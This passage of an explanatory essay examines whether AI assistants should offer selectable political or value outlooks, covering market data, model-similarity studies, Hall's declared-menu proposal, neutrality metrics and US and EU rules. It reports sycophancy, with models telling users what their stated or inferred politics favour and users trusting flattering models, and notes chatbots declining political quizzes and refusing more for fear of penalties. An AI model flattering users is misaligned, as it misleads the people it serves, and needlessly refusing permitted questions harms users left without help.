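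To test whether such conditions are realistic for values, the researchers treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers, then compared the models' answers with the groups' answers on American opinion surveys from 2017 and 2021. A weighted mixture of models matched a group's opinions better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match. The stronger condition was harder to satisfy, but two or three models covered every group reasonably well for most ways of dividing the population, and four or five did so for religion. However, the test measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the worst ones, and the models were not competing for users.

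The theory also assumes that users know which assistant serves them best. The sycophancy experiments give a reason to doubt this, because people trusted flattering models more. If users like the daughter pick the assistant that agrees with them, competition will reward agreement. The theory also leaves out harm to anyone except the user, such as the daughter's brother.

### How different are the rivals?

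Americans have several assistants to choose from. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Many people use more than one, so the figures add up to 116. The effective number of products is

116² / (44² + 24² + 17² + 14² + 8² + 6² + 3²) ≈ 4.3

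This figure counts someone who tried Grok once the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day, so actual use is probably more concentrated. It also doesn't measure how much the products differ.

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

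Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. When they looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format explain only part of the similarity. In their sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be, so the size of the problem is still unclear.

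Most of these requests were for creative writing or ideas, so they are weak evidence about contested values. The evidence on values also shows little variety, though, since the models in the five-country survey mostly shared a secular and self-expressive outlook. Someone with traditional values may therefore benefit less from another company entering the market than from one well-made preset in a product they already use.

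### Many decisions, one system

Similar products also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show how this can do harm even when the shared system is better than the alternatives. Their argument concerns accuracy, not tone or values. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or a somewhat more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked applicant still available.

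Under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy, both firms choose the algorithm but hire weaker applicants on average than if both had used their own evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name even if the ranking is wrong, whereas a separate evaluation would have added an independent judgment. Each firm still prefers the algorithm because the firm ignores how its choice affects the other. A firm that is better at finding the strongest applicant leaves a weaker pool behind. If the algorithm were accurate enough, its accuracy would outweigh the loss of independent judgment.

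Families competing for places in good care homes could face a similar problem if their assistants all ranked the homes the same way. A menu of value profiles would give little protection, because presets built on one model are likely to share its factual errors even if their values differ. A second opinion from a rival's model would help more, unless both models had learned the same mistake.

The danger may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

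### Products sold on their outlook

A few companies do advertise a different outlook. Elon Musk has promoted xAI's Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Gab, a social network with a largely right-wing following, offers an openly right-wing chatbot called Arya. Pew's table did not include Arya, and there seem to be no reliable public figures on who uses it.

Grok's history shows that an owner can change a product's outlook for every user at once. Fast Company (2025) reports that when Musk blamed the far left for a killing, Grok replied that the evidence didn't support the claim. Musk called this a "major fail" and promised to work on it. After the changes, Fast Company found posts that seemed to reflect Musk's own worldview. In an essay summarised by the news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that Grok's answers have nevertheless converged with its rivals'. Both accounts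 could be right if Grok's commentary on politicians is easier to shift than its answers to factual questions.

People may also choose Grok for reasons other than politics. Among American adults, 11% of men and 4% of women use it, according to Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini, Copilot* (2026). Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* describes Grok as losing ground on practical tasks and moving towards casual conversation, which suggests tone is part of its appeal.

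The clearest evidence of political sorting comes from X, where users can ask Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two did about equally well, agreeing with human fact-checkers 54.5% and 57.7% of the time. But these are public requests on a site that Musk owns, so they don't show how people choose an assistant for private advice.

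The partisan split in opinion about the AI industry looks more like a dispute about AI in general than a choice between rival assistants. Axios (2026) reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, and that OpenAI's reputation score is now 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly.

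According to a commentary in UnHerd, there is probably little market for an AI sold as telling people what they want to hear, because people need to believe they are getting the truth. But people may still choose a chatbot that matches their politics, as most did in the fact-checking experiment, because they consider its sources more truthful.

Another drawback of relying on rival products for variety is that each one bundles its values with other features. If the daughter wants a different outlook, she may have to accept a weaker model and different safety rules, and lose her old assistant's stored memory. With a preset, she could change the values and keep the rest. A brand is also more visible than a setting, so it may attract loyalty or hostility. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew that Grok had written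 them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not.

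## Should political outlooks be on the menu, and who should choose?

A provider willing to offer a "family duty" preset may hesitate to offer a "conservative" or "socialist" one, since critics will hold it responsible for every answer those presets produce. Governments have also begun to regulate how AI systems answer political questions.

Suppose the daughter asks whether the state should pay people who look after their parents at home. An assistant could handle this in three ways:

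- **A balanced default** gives everyone the main arguments, for instance that carers lose wages and save the state money, and that payments cost taxpayers and may draw people out of work.
- **A declared menu** lets her ask for a libertarian or a social democratic answer, and she knows which one she is reading.
- **Quiet adaptation** guesses her politics, perhaps from an old complaint about her tax bill, and gives her the case against the payments. Her brother might get the opposite case, and neither would know.

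### Hall's case for a declared menu

In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall argues for letting users choose a political outlook, mainly because he distrusts systems that quietly adapt to a user's politics. In his example, a user asks what to think about restricting gender-affirming care for minors. The system sees signs in the user's history of support for trans inclusion and gives the best case against restrictions. It leaves out both data suggesting that some treatments may do harm and the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted. Hall accepts that these facts might not change the user's mind, but says they would help the user talk to people who disagree. He doesn't think an assistant can just insist on neutrality when people keep asking for a view, because users dislike refusals and companies want to be helpful.

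Hall built a web app on Google's Gemini to see what a menu might feel like. It first gives a neutral answer, based on the instructions that several AI companies use for political topics. The user can then pick an openly ideological version. Each outlook is just a different set of instructions with some recommended reading, which Claude helped to write. One reader counted five outlooks, including libertarian and MAGA, and asked for more, such as social democrat, green and "Old School Republican". The reader also wanted people to be able to describe themselves in their own words if none fitted, which would turn a short menu into per-user tuning.

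Hall also sketched three ways to build the choice into an ordinary chatbot. The simplest offers, below the normal answer, a deeper analysis from a named point of view, but he worries that few people would accept the offer. Another shows two political answers side by side. This makes the disagreement obvious, but it gives people more to read, and somebody has to decide which two views to show. In the last, a "persona marketplace", users choose an outlook before they ask anything political.

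The marketplace is the most explicit of the three and probably the most annoying. Hall points out that most conversations with AI aren't political, and that users may forget what they chose or how to change it. *AI's Political Architecture*, a post in his newsletter Free Systems, cites a survey estimating that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. Each of them may do so only occasionally, however. An invitation that appears when politics comes up avoids bothering everyone else.

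Hall's other worry about the marketplace is echo chambers. The fact-checking experiment described earlier gives this some support, since most participants picked the chatbot that matched their politics. Showing two answers together deals with this best, but a left-right pair would be a poor guide to a dispute within one party. Carers' pay could easily cause such a dispute if some conservatives see it as support for families and others as a new welfare benefit.

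Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which has its own AI assistant, and from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Meta income is relevant because his proposal would leave the design of the menu to companies like Meta. He presents the proposal as something to test. He wants companies to study, among other questions, whether people learn more with a declared menu than with quiet adaptation, and how much less they would use an assistant that made them choose.

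### Who would write the outlooks?

A preset meant to represent conservatives can easily end up reflecting a programmer's idea of them. Hall thinks little separates a respectful persona from an offensive caricature, and he suggests three ways companies can avoid basing the personas on their own impressions.

Companies could work with political groups and tell users which group approved each persona. This would prevent most caricature, but a party has an incentive to leave out its own weak points, so the shared rule on accuracy would have to cover its text too. Companies could instead open a marketplace where any group can publish a persona. That would produce more variety, but the company would again have to make political judgments when deciding what to list first and what to remove. A third option is for companies to write the personas themselves and base each one on the published texts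 and speeches of a well-known politician. Users could then check the persona against its source, although few people agree with one politician about everything.

The people a persona describes can test it, no matter who wrote it. Hall mentions the "Ideological Turing Test", which someone passes by stating an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell the author from one of their own. A provider could mix a libertarian persona's answers with answers written by libertarians and ask other libertarians to pick out the persona's. Repeating this for each outlook costs money, which is another reason to start with a few outlooks.

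### Do people want political answers that agree with them?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and judge their slant. This produced 180,126 assessments. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models that Hall's newsletter compares. Grok came out as the most left-leaning and Gemini as roughly neutral.

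Survey respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the opposite, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

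The survey supports making the first answer neutral, with some reservations. People who like an answer may be slower to notice its slant, as participants in the sycophancy experiments were, so respondents may have judged answers neutral partly because they thought them good, rather than the reverse. Rating an answer for a survey also differs from asking an assistant for advice. Hall himself suspects that people want neutrality when they think about it and agreement when they are in the conversation. The survey also provides little evidence about how many people would ask for a second, slanted answer.

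### Can a default be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that an AI system cannot be strictly neutral. An assistant that declines to discuss carers' pay favours whichever side is already winning, because the current policy stays in place. A moderate answer isn't neutral either, since moderation is itself a political position. Even treating all views with respect puts tolerance ahead of other values. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from text and ratings produced by people with opinions. And because models' answers vary at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted reply.

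But the philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues build on this with eight ways to get closer to it. They rate each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose. Four of the eight are close to the designs discussed here:

| Technique | What the system does | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Usefulness, fairness, freedom | Safety, clarity |
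| Uniform neutrality | Gives the same answer whoever asks | Usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness | Freedom |
| System transparency | Tells users which way the system leans | Usefulness, clarity, freedom | Safety, fairness |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own politics | Usefulness, clarity, freedom | Safety, fairness |

The other four approaches are to refuse to answer, give a related fact instead, label individual answers as biased, and rely on a variety of competing systems.

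These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the last row is debatable. A system that mirrors people's politics is clear to them only if they know it is doing so. Unlike a declared menu, a system that did this without a label would lose its mark for clarity and much of its mark for freedom, because people can't reject an outlook they haven't noticed.

Neutrality also needs limits. In 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Hall uses the case to argue that a system should set out the trade-offs when a question depends on values and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. The default should be neutral about whether the state ought to pay carers, but not about what a given payment would cost.

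CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) offers a more exact target. CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. One way to write this is

neutral answer = the answer y with the largest value of min a(g, y), taking the minimum over the sides g

where a(g, y) is the share of side g that approves of answer y. Suppose 90% of the left and 30% of the right approve of one answer about carers' pay, and 30% of the left and 85% of the right approve of another. A third gets 65% and 60%. The lowest figures are 30%, 30% and 60%, so the rule picks the third. Because it counts approvals, it avoids the problem with hidden scores that Shirali and colleagues identified.

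Somebody still has to decide which groups the rule counts as sides. Including a small extreme group would change the result if 1% of its members approved of the balanced answer and 40% approved of an answer with only 5% approval on both the left and the right. The balanced answer's lowest approval would fall to 1%, so the extreme answer would win with a lowest approval of 5%. To prevent this, a provider would have to leave such groups out or give them less weight, and either choice is political.

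### What the companies do now

The companies' published rules mostly aim for a balanced default. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should give context on most moral questions without taking a stance. Anthropic's constitution has Claude offer balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions, though businesses that build on Claude can change this. When Brookings, an American think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went further and repeatedly declined to answer, while the other chatbots' guardrails were easy to get around (Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*).

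Whether the defaults are balanced in practice depends on the test. Anthropic's own test compares how a model handles matching requests from opposite sides. Two Claude models scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves. He and his co-authors also found that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

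For the Washington Post, Schaul (2026) put political questions to several models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. The test limited answers to 30 words (AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*), which leaves little room for a second view. In an earlier test by Fisher and colleagues, which had no such limit, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, though GPT-4o also did the labelling. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually gave both sides within it.

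Such tests may also measure the model's guess about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. They changed only one opening sentence, in which the person asking gave their politics or said nothing about them:

| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' views |
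|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models had less room to move left than right, which probably explains part of the difference between the two shifts. But they also seemed to treat the unnamed person as someone on the left. When the researchers asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the option Democrats favoured 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

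This experiment shows that a default can already contain at least two political profiles, even if no menu lists them. A conservative who mentions their politics may get conservative answers and conclude that the assistant shares their views, while an auditor who mentions nothing concludes that it leans left. To offer a single default, a provider would have to train the model to give both of them the same answer, or at least tell users when it has adapted. The users in the experiment stated their politics, so it doesn't show how well a model can infer them from past conversations.

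### What the American rules allow

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The neutrality requirement bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

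A declared menu fits that exception well, because a civil servant who selects a libertarian answer has asked for the judgment and can see the label. Quiet adaptation fits less clearly, because a political guess drawn from someone's history is neither requested nor visible unless the system displays it. Hall reads the government's approach as encouraging models to infer what users want, but the order doesn't mention inference. The ban includes the word "intentionally," so a lean that the developer never meant to create seems to fall outside it.

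The order lets companies demonstrate openness by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions, specifications or test results. This is weaker than labeling the answer itself, because few users will read these documents. The order also isn't entirely neutral, since the only ideology it names as an example of dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put both conditions into new contracts and to let staff report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. The guidance exempts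 national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, proposed a stricter contract clause that would require contractors to "ensure" that a model is unbiased. An earlier draft had asked only for commercial efforts to do so. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the government could run unannounced tests with benchmarks it would not have to reveal beforehand. A menu would make such tests harder to interpret, because a socialist preset that works as intended would fail any test of neutrality. Testers would have to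 check whether the default is balanced and whether each preset matches its label.

All of these are purchasing rules, so they apply to chatbots that the government buys but not to the ChatGPT that the daughter uses at home. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as a deceptive practice. The proposal would apply to her assistant. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully and making clear that other goals come ahead of what consumers asked for or would expect. A clearly labelled preset should be acceptable, since the user asked for the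 slant. Adapting to users without telling them might not be, though a company could argue that it was giving people what they wanted.

Deciding what counts as ideology is harder. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the proposal could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), objected that training a useful model always involves choices about values. If they are right, companies would have something to disclose about every default, and the FTC would have to decide which values consumers already expect.

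The history of broadcasting is a reason to be cautious about legally requiring balance. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy altogether. AI companies that fear penalties for slant could likewise make their assistants refuse more political questions.

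### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with personalisation rather than ideology. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 adds a requirement for very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

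Applying this to assistants would let everyone opt out of having answers quietly adapted to them. The unadapted answers could still be slanted, because a feed or an assistant can have the same slant for everybody.

The law fits chatbots poorly, however, because it was written for services that rank or suggest information, whereas an assistant composes an answer. It is most likely to apply to chatbots through ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for that function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for very large services, but the duties for such services depend on designation. Even then, Article 38 would apply most clearly to the choice and order of sources. It is much less certain that it would require an unpersonalised version of the written answer, which is where an inferred outlook would have the most effect.

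### Versions set by country

A provider can also choose a profile by location. Press reports have described a ChatGPT adapted for the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Handling the local Arabic dialect better, like translating into French, does not create a new value profile, but leaving out what local law forbids or presenting politics as the government would like does change the substance.

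There is a fair argument for national versions. The current defaults already reflect national values. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports research finding that models tend to take on the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. Political advice suited to one country also tends to work poorly in another. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* discusses AI models that told left-wing voters in Japan to vote for the communist party. A menu designed for American politics would probably do no better there, since "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things in different countries.

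The objection is that a state then chooses for its citizens. An Emirati who disagreed with the government could pick another outlook from a menu, but would get the official one in a version fixed by location. The people it suits worst may be those who most need an alternative. The objection is weaker in a democracy, where voters can remove a government that interferes with their assistants, but a majority could still impose its outlook on everyone else. Country is also a crude way to sort people, as the toxicity ratings showed.

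The American guidance lets agencies ask vendors about any changes made to comply with another government's rules, and the proposed contract clause would require contractors to report such changes within 30 days of winning a contract. Ordinary users need the same information. OpenAI has promised to be open about significant changes it makes to follow local law. That disclosure is most useful in the answer itself, where readers can see that something was left out because of the law.

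A provider can use local knowledge without locking users into a local version. It could write presets with people in each country, make a local one the default there, and let users anywhere switch to another. The law might still forbid some answers, but the government would no longer decide which outlook a citizen starts with and has to keep.
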